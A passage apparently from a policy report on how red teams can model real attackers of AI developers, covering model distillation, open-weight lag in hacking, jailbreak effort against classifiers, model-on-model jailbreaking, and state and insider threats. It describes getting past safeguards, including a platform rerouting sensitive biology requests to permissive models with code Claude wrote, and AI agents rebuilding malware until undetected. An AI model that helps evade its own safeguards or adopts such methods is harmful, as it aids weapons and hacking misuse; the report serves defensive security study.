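| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges observed (at least) | Average per day |
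|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax set up a reselling service through a shell company. Anthropic competes with all seven companies, and outsiders can't check how it identified them, so the figures warrant some caution.

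Few criminals could train a model on millions of exchanges, but several of these companies publish their models' weights, which gives everyone else whatever abilities they copied. Claude's safeguards don't carry over to the copy. Anthropic also found that a distilled model can become more dangerous in biology or hacking even when the copied conversations contain little about either subject.

During one of these campaigns, Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, but Alibaba quickly moved to another set. An attacker who needs only a few thousand answers would produce far less traffic to notice, although requests for help with hacking may set off alarms that ordinary programming requests don't.

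Stealing the weights gives an attacker the most access, because the thief immediately gets the full model without safeguards or monitoring, even if the developer never planned to release it. It is also much harder than the other routes, such as buying an account or stealing a customer's key, which don't require entering the developer's network.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Attackers can download an open-weight model without deceiving anyone, and its safeguards do little to stop them. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks, but asking again a few times was enough to get it to comply. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu (known abroad as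 Z.ai), refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks in one evaluation.

Hardware is a more serious limit. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) puts Kimi K3.1 Pro in the three-trillion-parameter class. At one byte per parameter, just holding the model in memory would take 38 of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100 chips. The chips would cost about $1.5 million at the price Zhang gives, or roughly $170 an hour to rent at $4.50 per chip. An attacker can avoid that expense by paying a hosting company for each request, but the company might notice the misuse. An attacker working entirely at home has to use a smaller model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware catch up with the best models within a year.

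Estimates of how far larger open-weight models lag behind closed ones vary. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) used Epoch AI's index of hacking tests. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a general index and looked for the day a publicly available closed model first reached the open-weight model's score. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), had tested GLM-5.2 a few months earlier.

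| Estimate | Ability | Open-weight model | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.1 | 93 days |
| Lee and Barry, October | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI | Long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
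| CAISI, July | General | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |

Raschka's figure is half of Lee and Barry's partly because the best open-weight model overall isn't necessarily the best at hacking. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed hacking data before it published the weights. Its previous model, Kimi K3, was already weak at hacking. It scored 32.2 per cent in a joint British and American test, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top US models, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). An attacker could try to train the missing skill back in, though OpenAI found with gpt-oss that adding ability was much harder than removing refusals.

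The lag also depends on the date it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December because 29 days had passed. If no better open-weight hacking model appeared after mid-October, the lag Lee and Barry reported would also have grown to about eight months by early December.

Open-weight models don't always lag furthest in hacking, since CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2. The developer's choices seem to matter a lot. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai wanted GLM-5.3 to be better at programming and also got a model that was very good at finding security flaws. Z.ai then delayed publishing the weights because of the risk.

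The measured lag of open models can also depend on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones. This is probably because developers train their models, deliberately or not, on questions similar to those in public tests. Breaking into a company's network is more like a private test, because nobody has published the answers, so estimates based on public tests may overstate what attackers using open-weight models can do.

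For hacking, six to seven months is the more relevant figure, but Mantell and Stewart (2026) warn in *The Epoch Brief* that some of the scores behind it come from only a few tests. None of these estimates measures the lag in biology.

### How long a red team's lead lasts

Suppose a red team tests a company's network on 1 December 2026 with the best closed model, released that day. The developer switches off the model's safeguards for the test. If open-weight models trail the best closed models in hacking by six and a half months, attackers using open-weight models will have something equally good by mid-June 2027. Until then, the red team's model will be at least as good as theirs, but after that the test will no longer represent what they can do.

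The clock starts when the closed model comes out, which may be well before the test. If the red team's model had already been available for two months on 1 December, the lead would end in mid-April. The company also needs time to fix what the red team finds. To keep ahead, it has to finish the repairs from each new test before open-weight attackers catch up with the model used in the previous one:

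*longest gap between tests = lag − age of the model when tested − time for repairs*

If the lag is six and a half months, the model is one month old and repairs take two months, the company has to test every three and a half months. If the lag is three months, it could not keep up even if it tested continuously. A bank that tests every three years, as EU rules normally require, would face better-equipped attackers for most of that period.

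This calculation assumes that future models will catch up as quickly as past ones. AISI cautions that GLM-5.2 matched models from before the large advances in AI hacking in April 2026, so its lag doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will repeat those advances. Most companies can't get a closed model without its safeguards. Their red teams can instead use the best open-weight model, which represents attackers who use open-weight models today but gives the company no lead over them.

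The lead also doesn't apply to someone who uses a stolen key to access a current closed model and gets past its safeguards. A red team should therefore try both the newest closed model with its safeguards in place and the best model it can get without safeguards.

### What extra computing power adds

Two attackers with the same model can get very different results if one can afford to run it longer. Evaluators usually measure the length of a run in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Zhang concludes from AISI's 2026 work on larger token budgets that earlier tests underestimated attackers because they stopped the models too soon.

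Raising the token limit can greatly increase what a model can do. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* describes a test in which GPT-5.3 Codex could complete half of the hacking tasks that take a human expert about 3.1 hours. When the evaluators repeated its failed tasks with a higher limit of 10 million tokens, that figure rose to 10.5 hours. A red team that used the smaller limit would have thought the same model much less dangerous.

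AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per run in a simulated attack on a company network. The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. At list prices, a full run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An amateur with $1,000 could afford 11 runs with Opus, 21 with GLM-5.2 or 840 with DeepSeek.

Cheap runs don't guarantee success. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 until step 11, on average, and then got stuck. DeepSeek did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier. More runs may not get models like GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek any further.

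More recent closed models get stuck less easily. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. With their safeguards off, both models got through it in every completed run, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Antipov (2026), in *Двенадцать попыток — двенадцать успехов. GPT-6.2 прошла сложнейший киберполигон AISI*, reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. For this task, access to the right model mattered far more than the attacker's budget.

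It is also becoming harder to know when a test has used enough computing power. Tillman (2026) argues in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* that some models now keep improving when they use far more computing power on a task than they ever did in training. An evaluator who stops at a convenient limit can't assume the model has reached its best performance.

Attackers can also use computing power to improve the agent before an attack. Wei's *The “Bubble” of Risk* describes a Princeton study in which researchers improved an agent using 8 hours on a single H100 chip, or the equivalent, for about $36. They let the agent retry tasks, take more steps and learn from its own attempts, without outside help. Its success rate on a set of hacking puzzles rose by more than 40 per cent relative to its starting rate, so an agent that had solved half of the puzzles would now solve more than 70 per cent.

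Hacking suits this method because the agent can usually tell whether an attack worked. Wei notes that retrying is harder when each action leaves a lasting trace, as it would on a network whose owner is watching. The researchers were also experts, and an amateur with $36 might not get the same result. But $36 is so little that a red team has no good reason to skip this step. At the same hourly rate, $1,000 would pay for about 220 hours on such a chip, nearly 28 times as many as the study used.

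### When one model attacks another

Attackers can also use one model to try to persuade another to ignore its safeguards. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models. The attacking models were open-weight, and the researchers had removed their refusals. The targets included closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

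More capable models were better attackers, but success depended mainly on how the attacker's capability compared with the target's. Attacks often worked when the attacker was at least as capable as its target, and success fell sharply when the target was more capable. Four early Llama models from Meta resisted attacks much better than their general ability would suggest. Panfilov and colleagues take this as a sign that heavy safety training can protect a model for longer.

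Combined with the open-weight lag, this result suggests that a new closed model is safest from such attacks in its first months and becomes easier to attack as open-weight models overtake it, even if the model itself doesn't change. General ability matters more here than hacking skill, so Raschka's figure of about three months is probably the better guide. The study tested only persuasion in conversation, with models from 2025 or earlier, so the exact success rates may not apply to current models.

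### Attackers' money and time

Records of past attacks suggest that most terrorists could afford a lot of AI use. The table compares the costs Zhang collected with the $85 that AISI's longest runs cost with Opus.

| Attack | Cost in 2026 prices | Runs the same money would buy |
|---|---|---|
| Stabbing of a British member of parliament, 2010 | At most $75 | None |
| Nearly all of forty plots in Western Europe, 1994–2013 | Under $50,000 | Up to about 590 |
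| September 11 attacks, 2001 | About $900,000 | About 10,600 |
| Aum Shinrikyo's sarin programme, 1990s | About $69 million | About 810,000 |

These attackers had other things to buy, and they may have had more money than they spent. Still, even a plot's budget of a few thousand dollars would cover dozens of long runs. A test that limits a terrorist to a few cheap attempts therefore needs another justification, such as the attacker's lack of time or skill.

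Costs also vary widely. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, spent at least 1,380 times as much as almost any of the forty European plots cost. It is also the only case in the table that involved making a chemical weapon, so a developer that based a weapons test on the typical plot would leave out the most relevant attacker.

Time is harder to measure because the available records cover different parts of an attack. Of Zhang's 272 American terrorism cases, only about 5 per cent took less than a day to plan, while 98 per cent took less than three years. Zhang's quartiles imply that half took more than 95 days and a quarter more than 285. (Zhang also gives 20 to 95 days as the range for the middle half of cases, but by those quartiles it covers only a quarter of them.)

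For hacking, Zhang uses figures from Google's Mandiant on how long intruders stayed inside a network before anyone detected them. In 2025 the median was 14 days:

| Time before detection | Share of intrusions |
|---|---|
| Up to a week | 42% |
| 8 to 30 days | 20% |
| 31 days to six months | 27% |
| Six months to a year | 6% |
| More than a year | 6% |

These figures depend on the defenders as much as the attackers. An intruder whom the staff noticed on day 14 may have taken everything on day 2. The figures also leave out intruders whom nobody noticed and the time attackers spent preparing. Even so, a red team with only two weeks inside a network can't show whether the owner would catch an intruder who stays for months, as more than a third of these intruders did.

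AI can shorten some stages of an attack much more than others. Anthropic describes a ShinyHunters affiliate who went from one stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. But extra computing power can't make an employee open an email or a company install faulty software any sooner. A red team could simulate a patient attacker by giving its agents a large token budget and spreading the test over several months, with people checking in only occasionally.

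### Whether guarding closed models still matters

Anthropic had restricted Claude Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking skills, to selected users. In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open-weight models had caught up so far that it was no longer possible to keep such skills from malicious people. If attackers can soon download an equally good model, a developer might wonder why it should spend so much on protecting its own.

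That was premature, at least for Mythos. In October, six months after Mythos Preview appeared, Mantell and Stewart reported that the best open-weight model scored 160 on Epoch AI's hacking index, compared with 165 for Mythos Preview. By then the best closed models had reached 171. Open-weight models may well pass 165 soon, but attackers who want the strongest hacking model will still have a reason to break into a closed one.

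The delay also gives defenders time to prepare. AISI points out that they can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar models without safeguards. This helps only if people install the fixes, so a six-month lead helps little if an organisation takes a year to update its software. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 studied Firefox security fixes that the developers had published but users hadn't yet received. It built working attacks on six versions of the browser for about $1,000 each.

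Safeguards on closed models may also slow the development of open-weight models. Before it released GLM-5.3, Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model. Anthropic says its safeguards spoiled so much of the result that Zhipu gave up. Zhipu's employees then switched to the older Opus 4.6 and to another American company's best model, because they thought those had weaker safeguards. GLM-5.3 still became the best open-weight model at hacking. One developer's safeguards therefore help much less if a competitor's model is nearly as capable and easier to copy.

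Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos between December 2025 and August 2026, although it found many cases with weaker versions of Claude. This is some evidence that strong safeguards drive attackers to other models. It isn't conclusive, because Anthropic may have missed some misuse and, according to Raschka's dates, Fable 5 came out only in June.

Guarding a model's hacking skills matters less as open-weight models catch up with it. Once they have, someone the closed model refuses can download another that won't. If the developer dropped its safeguards and monitoring, though, it would no longer see the attackers who stay on its service. A developer with a limited red-team budget should spend most of it on its newest models, including unreleased ones. Stealing one of these would give an attacker abilities that might otherwise take six months or more to reach the public.

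## What is known about state-backed attackers

States are the attackers best equipped to steal an unreleased model, and their capabilities are the hardest to estimate. An intelligence service can save its best methods for a few targets, because a method that defenders have seen may not work again, whereas criminal gangs have to attack often to make a living and so leave evidence such as victims and ransom notes. Victims often don't disclose attacks, and investigators who find an intrusion can rarely prove who ordered it. RAND's figures for OC4 and OC5, its two levels for state operations, therefore depend heavily on expert judgment.

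### Three operations that came to light

In 2010 a Belarusian antivirus company found Stuxnet, a program that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. The plant's control network had no internet connection, so the program spread on USB sticks. It exploited four previously unknown flaws in Windows, and parts of it were signed with certificates stolen from two Taiwanese hardware companies. It changed the speed of the centrifuges while showing the operators normal readings. Researchers later found a version from 2007 or earlier. Most experts attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, which have never officially acknowledged it.

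In 2016 the Shadow Brokers, a group whose members have never been publicly identified, began publishing hacking tools that researchers linked to the US National Security Agency (NSA). One tool, EternalBlue, exploited a Windows flaw that the NSA had reportedly used for more than five years. Microsoft fixed the flaw a month before the tool became public, but many organisations hadn't installed the update. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware, which the American and British governments blame on North Korea, used EternalBlue to infect more than 200,000 computers.

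In 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins on a test system were taking half a second too long. He traced the delay to XZ Utils, a compression program included in most versions of Linux. Someone using the name Jia Tan had contributed useful code to the project for more than two years, won the maintainer's trust and then added a backdoor. The patience and skill involved suggest that a state was behind the attack, but no government has publicly attributed it.

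These cases show the minimum that attackers can do. By 2010 at least one state could combine several previously unknown flaws in an attack on an isolated network, and someone, perhaps a state, later spent two years getting into software that other people install. A 12-week red team can't carry out a two-year infiltration, but the owner could plant a faulty component at the start of the test and see whether anyone notices.

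The number of such operations is much harder to infer, since luck or a leak exposed all three. AI may also have changed the value of a secret flaw. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that some software makers now fix hundreds of flaws in one update, and that the Linux kernel project fixed more than a thousand in a month. A state can no longer count on a flaw staying unfixed for five years, although it can use AI to look for replacements.

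### What intelligence agencies say in public

Governments know about some attacks that never become public. Assessments by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the spy agency GCHQ, draw on classified intelligence as well as industry, academic and public sources, according to its *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*. Outsiders can't check the classified part, but the NCSC ties its wording to a standard probability scale, on which "highly likely" means roughly 80 to 90 per cent.

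In its annual review of November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged it highly likely that China, Russia and other states would routinely use AI in cyber operations by 2028. *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agency considers China's activity the most sophisticated and sustained, and China the state best placed to use AI against critical infrastructure. It considers Russia the most audacious. Britain and the EU blame a unit of Russia's security service, the FSB, for a failed attack on Poland's electricity grid in December 2025 that could have cut off power to 500,000 people. China, Russia and Iran have repeatedly denied such accusations (The Straits Times, *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*, 2026).

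The NCSC doesn't expect AI to change what hostile states want, but it says in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is highly likely to make attackers faster and more efficient and let them work on a larger scale. It is less clear how soon this will happen. In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, warned that the change would take months, not years. At the start of November, Martin reported that experts had not yet seen attackers exploit more flaws, even though software makers were finding far more of them.

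Three weeks later the agency reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the attackers were using freely available hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access, and none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. The warning covers attackers in general, so we can't tell from it how much states have gained from AI.

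Counts of state attacks are no better as a measure of strength. Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* (2026) takes its figure from Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive. In the year to August 2026, the agency rated only 80 incidents of any kind as nationally significant. If each attack counts as one incident, at least 120 of the 200 fell below that level. Those attacks may have failed or been quiet preparation for something worse.

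The agency also has an interest in alarming organisations that neglect their security, and its critics have interests too. *UK agency alleges China AI cyberattack threat* (Guo and Li, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes a Chinese security executive who calls the accusations grandstanding and says Western countries lead in turning AI into a weapon. The article also cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic was helping the NSA use its Mythos model for offensive operations. If the report is right, a state with a cooperative AI developer can use a model that other attackers would have to steal.

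The main drawback of these assessments for a red team is that they don't include budgets, staff numbers or success rates, only rankings of states and descriptions of their intentions. They can help a developer decide which states to worry about, but not how many testers to hire.

### A Russian group that automated its work

Anthropic gives much more detail about GTG-20006, a Russian espionage operator. Its activity matches public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service. GTG-20006's targets included ministries, embassies, think tanks and defence companies, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It copied mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components and spent several days studying a stolen drone vision system. It broke into at least three companies that run hotel wi-fi to reach their guests, and targeted the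 WhatsApp accounts of at least two former senior Ukrainian officials. It also stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government agency in North Africa.

AI agents registered web addresses, set up servers, sent phishing emails and watched for victims who responded. They also extracted and sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Other agents checked whether security products had started to detect the group's malware. If so, the agents altered and rebuilt it until the products no longer detected it.

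To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a security company needs a day to recognise each new version of the malware. If people then take a week to rebuild it, the malware works for one day in eight, but if AI agents take an hour, it works for 24 hours out of every 25. A red-team exercise that ends when defenders first detect the testers' malware would miss what made this group dangerous, so the testers should be allowed to rebuild it and continue.

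People still chose the targets and reviewed the stolen material. Otherwise they stepped in mainly to improve the instructions that the agents followed.

Russia may be able to do more than this evidence shows. The group used weaker versions of Claude, and a state has good reason not to reveal its best methods on an American company's service. The group broke in mainly by tricking people into approving a login, which requires no secret software flaw. State-linked users can also divide their work between models. A China-based defence researcher used Claude to write software for electronic warfare while running a private model on an internal network. Anthropic could ban the researcher's account but not switch off the private model.

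The case is better evidence about routine state espionage. GTG-20006 automated long sequences of steps, as did GTG-1002, the group behind the 2025 campaign that Anthropic linked to China. A red team that represents a state should therefore do the same.

### Scientists with covert accounts

The same report describes five cases of researchers using Claude for biology that could support weapons development. Anthropic withheld their names, institutions and countries, and doesn't claim that any of them intended harm.

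| Subject | User | What Claude did | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya, a virus spread by mosquitoes | Scientists planning work at a military institute, through a platform that evaded Anthropic's regional restrictions | Edited later research documents | Blocked the original grant application |
| Bird flu | A researcher with a credible institution in a region Anthropic doesn't serve | Helped with planning, data analysis and writing for several weeks | Confined the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models |
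| Orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox | A customer of a reseller, for a state-associated laboratory | Drafted a complete grant application in about an hour | Did not block it |
| Animal venoms | A researcher in a state-supported programme | Helped build a catalogue of toxins and software for designing related molecules | Mostly did not block it |
| Several toxins | A researcher in a national programme | Helped with redesign and wrote progress reports that kept the toxins' identities vague | Mostly did not block it |

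Claude gave some help in all five cases, although headlines such as WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* could give the impression that the safeguards had stopped this research. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind the chikungunya platform, its operator returned within days and changed the platform to send sensitive biology requests to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this because the operator described the task as fixing unnecessary refusals.

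Anthropic also looked at 30 days of activity associated with what it calls "adversarial state institutions" and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable dual-use potential, meaning the results could serve peaceful or harmful ends. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, points out that the company didn't say how many had this potential, so readers can't tell whether the five published cases are rare exceptions.

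Anthropic designed the safeguards mainly to stop novices from making known weapons, since it had judged that its 2025 models were too weak to help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. But the people in these cases were trained scientists, and much of their work concerned new research rather than known weapons. A virologist who wants help with a grant application is harder to recognise as an attacker than a novice who asks for a recipe, because thousands of honest scientists make similar requests.

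Suppose 10,000 biologists ask similar questions and ten of them work for a weapons programme. If those ten send requests that look like everyone else's, a filter that stops half of them will also stop about 5,000 honest scientists. Anthropic concludes that a filter can't detect intent in this kind of research. The company wants to check users' identities and institutions, keep enough data to notice misuse, and offer its strongest biology capabilities only through programmes for trusted users.

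A red team of novices would not have exposed this gap, however many jailbreaks it had. The developer would need trained biologists with a plausible but harmless project, several accounts, and permission to switch to a competitor's model after a refusal. It should measure how much of the project they complete and whether its investigators link the accounts. Counting refusals alone would be misleading, because a scientist can get useful help without asking a forbidden question.

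### The case for ordinary science

Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that all the pathogens in the report occur naturally in some part of the world and threaten public health, so studying them isn't suspicious in itself. A military institute isn't necessarily working on weapons either. The US military, for example, funds research on infectious diseases to protect its troops.

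The covert accounts are more suspicious, but scientists in countries that Anthropic doesn't serve may simply want the same tools as their American and European competitors. Koblentz accepts that secrecy can be a sign of a weapons programme, but thinks it would be a leap to treat these cases as evidence of one. *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), advises readers neither to dismiss the findings nor to overreact.

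On the public evidence, ordinary science explains most of the five cases better than a weapons programme does. The vague progress reports fit that explanation least well, although researchers also hide details for commercial or bureaucratic reasons. But even if the researchers are innocent, their work could still be part of a weapons programme. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, a Soviet programme in which thousands of scientists worked on biological weapons, most of them believing that their research was basic or defensive.

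To settle the question, Koblentz would look at the researchers' publications, institutions and funding, and other evidence that their country has a weapons programme. Anthropic withheld most of that information to protect the scientists, so the governments it informed are better placed to judge than the public. Anthropic claims that state-linked researchers routinely evade its controls, which its own records can support. It doesn't make the broader claim that the cases are evidence of an imminent biological threat.

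### Help that Anthropic could not rule out

Zhang recounts that in February 2026 Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4.6 might help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Helping such a programme is harder than helping someone with a science degree, because the programme has its own experts. Anthropic's tests could no longer exclude the possibility, but they did not show that Opus 4.6 had helped a state or would do so.

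Suppose a developer gives a model to some expert teams, withholds it from others, and compares how long they take to finish a project. If the standard deviation of the teams' times is 30 per cent of the average, a trial with about seven teams in each group would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that the model halves the time. Detecting a 10 per cent saving with the same probability would take about 140 teams in each group. No developer could recruit 280 teams of weapons-relevant experts, and the teams couldn't ethically do the real work anyway.

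A developer can hope to rule out dramatic help for states, but not modest help. Modest help is less worrying, because a state that wants to finish a programme 10 per cent sooner may be able to do so by hiring more scientists. The difficult cases are in between, such as a model that might solve a problem that has held up a programme for years. Ordinary test questions are unlikely to include that problem, since only the people running the programme know what it is.

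By September, Anthropic was saying it could no longer assure people that its current models were too weak to help sophisticated users. It had launched Claude Fable 5 with restrictions on a wide range of dual-use biology. That is a reasonable precaution when a test is inconclusive, though much of the burden falls on honest biologists.

### Insiders

A state can get a technology company's data by recruiting an employee instead of breaking in. The best evidence of this comes from court cases. In 2022 an American jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, of acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia. He had passed on information about users in return for money and a luxury watch.

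In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about the systems Google uses to train AI. The economic espionage charge required proof that he intended or knew the theft would benefit a foreign government, but not that the government asked for it. The case therefore shows that an employee of a leading AI developer could take valuable secrets to help China, without establishing that Chinese intelligence recruited him.

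American prosecutors have documented North Korean workers using false identities to get remote jobs at hundreds of US companies, mainly to earn money for the state. Some of them also stole data.

Such court cases can't show how many agents have gone uncaught, so beyond them there is mostly suspicion. People often assume that foreign intelligence services have agents at all the leading AI developers, which is plausible given what those companies have. Suspicion based on nationality is a poor substitute for evidence because it would fall on many loyal employees and miss people of other nationalities who took bribes.

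A red team can test for insider theft without knowing who is disloyal. The company can give testers an ordinary researcher's account, then an administrator's, and see what they could copy with each before someone noticed. The results will be useful whether the real threat is a spy, a disgruntled employee or someone using an honest employee's stolen password.

### Plan for states or leave them to governments?

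Developers have good reason to leave defense against the strongest states to governments. A company has no spies in a foreign intelligence service, can't arrest anyone and can't threaten to retaliate. No commercial red team can match an OC5 operation, and a developer that tried might spend its whole security budget simulating exotic attacks and leave old software without updates.

But states sometimes use ordinary methods. In the NCSC review, most successful attacks relied on known flaws, stolen passwords or deception, and 88 per cent of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways. Those figures cover all attackers, not just states, but GTG-20006 also got in largely by deceiving people. A developer that ignores states because it can't stop the most capable ones will also fail to stop simpler state operations.

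Misuse of accounts is even harder to leave to governments, because the developer sees it first. Governments may also not be ready to take over. Gounder reports that Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, said in September that no US policy required developers to evaluate their models for biological risks to national security. But leaving the work to companies could give them too much power. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that companies were making value judgements for the whole of society without democratic oversight, according to WDBO.

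It makes more sense for developers and governments to divide the work by method than by attacker. A developer should plan for state attacks that use a covert account, a stolen password, a known flaw or a single disloyal employee, and its red team should start with that kind of access. Governments should warn developers about the groups targeting them, help to investigate suspected agents and test the most important defences with methods that only an intelligence service has. If a model would be catastrophic in a hostile state's hands and no government will help to protect it, a stronger red team won't be enough, and the developer has to decide whether to keep the model.

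## How far a red team's result carries over to real attackers

Even a well-chosen red team differs from real attackers. Its result shows only what a few people achieved under certain rules in a limited time, so the owner has to allow for those differences before drawing conclusions about attackers.

### How a hired team differs from an attacker

| Difference | What makes the team weaker | What makes the team stronger |
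|---|---|---|
| Legal limits | It can't threaten employees, or attack a supplier that hasn't agreed | Nothing significant |
| Fixed time | It can't wait months for a new flaw or a careless employee | It works on one target until the end date |
| Permission | It has to stop before doing real damage | It doesn't fear arrest, so it can take risks and try again after defenders notice it |
| Inside knowledge | It may not know what a disloyal employee knows | The owner can give it passwords, source code and advice |
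| Motive | Its fee usually doesn't depend on success | It won't leave for an easier target |
| Numbers | A few testers try a limited range of ideas | They share what they learn, while separate attackers often start from nothing |

A red team's lack of time is especially hard to make up for. Suppose a usable flaw appears in a company's software twice a year on average, at random, and stays open for two weeks. A 12-week test has about a 42 per cent chance of overlapping with at least one such flaw, compared with about 88 per cent for an attacker who watches for a year.

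Giving testers inside knowledge or access can make up for some of the time they lack, but it changes what the result means. If the owner gives testers an employee's login and they reach the model's weights in one attempt out of four, the 25 per cent applies only to attackers who already have a login. For a criminal with a 20 per cent chance of getting one, the overall chance is 5 per cent. RAND's experts gave a top-priority state operation more than an 80 per cent chance of deceiving or bribing staff at an average technology company. If doing so produced a login, the operation's overall chance would be at least 20 per cent. The same test result therefore implies very different risks from different attackers, and the owner needs threat intelligence to estimate how likely each is to get a login.

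A red team can look more dangerous than it is because its testers have permission to attack. They can often carry on after the defenders catch them, whereas a real thief may lose all access. The team's report should therefore record when the defenders would have stopped a real attack, as well as how far the testers eventually got.

### Hours spent on safeguards

Effort is easier to measure in safeguard tests, because testers can log their hours while all trying to get answers to the same forbidden questions. Anthropic has run such tests on its "constitutional classifiers", which screen users' messages to Claude and its replies. In a bounty programme that it described in February 2025, it offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that got detailed answers to ten questions. It then let the public try to get answers to eight questions from a revised version, and in January 2026 it reported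 on a newer version that needs less computing power.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, reports how long the institute's own experts took against two leading systems released six months apart. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, compares different subjects on a single model.

| Test | Effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's bounty | Over 3,000 hours by 183 people | Nobody got detailed answers to all ten questions |
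| Anthropic's public trial | About 3,700 hours by 339 people | Four people got past all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak |
| Anthropic's newer classifiers | Over 1,700 hours | Nobody got answers to all eight questions as detailed as an unguarded model's |
| AISI, earlier system, biology | 10 minutes | Universal jailbreak, using a publicly known weakness |
| AISI, later system, biology | Over 7 hours | Universal jailbreak, which the experts had to invent |
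| *State of Jailbreaks*, biology | About 5 hours | Jailbreak |
| *State of Jailbreaks*, other harms | About 10 minutes | Jailbreak |

The gap between the bounty's 3,000 hours and AISI's seven suggests that hours of testing aren't all equally productive. At one universal jailbreak every seven hours, the bounty would have produced more than 400. AISI doesn't name the two systems, so Anthropic's may have been much harder to break. But AISI's testers are specialists, while Anthropic's bounty hunters averaged only about 16 hours each. AISI expects a novice to take far longer than its experts to develop an attack like the seven-hour one.

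By December 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, so a red team that fails to break a new system should suspect that it hasn't searched for long enough. However, AISI measures only whether the model complies, and an answer that breaks the rules may still be wrong or useless to a novice.

Results for one subject or developer don't carry over well to others. The model in *State of Jailbreaks* took about 30 times as long to break on biological misuse as on other harms. FAR.AI found similar differences between developers when it tested four models under identical conditions. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 withstood the attacks, but that breaking either Gemini 3.1 Pro or Grok 4.5 cost less than $300. That is less than a third of RAND's budget for an amateur attacker, although someone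 with the money might still lack the skill. An attacker who spends more than FAR.AI's testers did might also break the other two models.

### What a failure rules out

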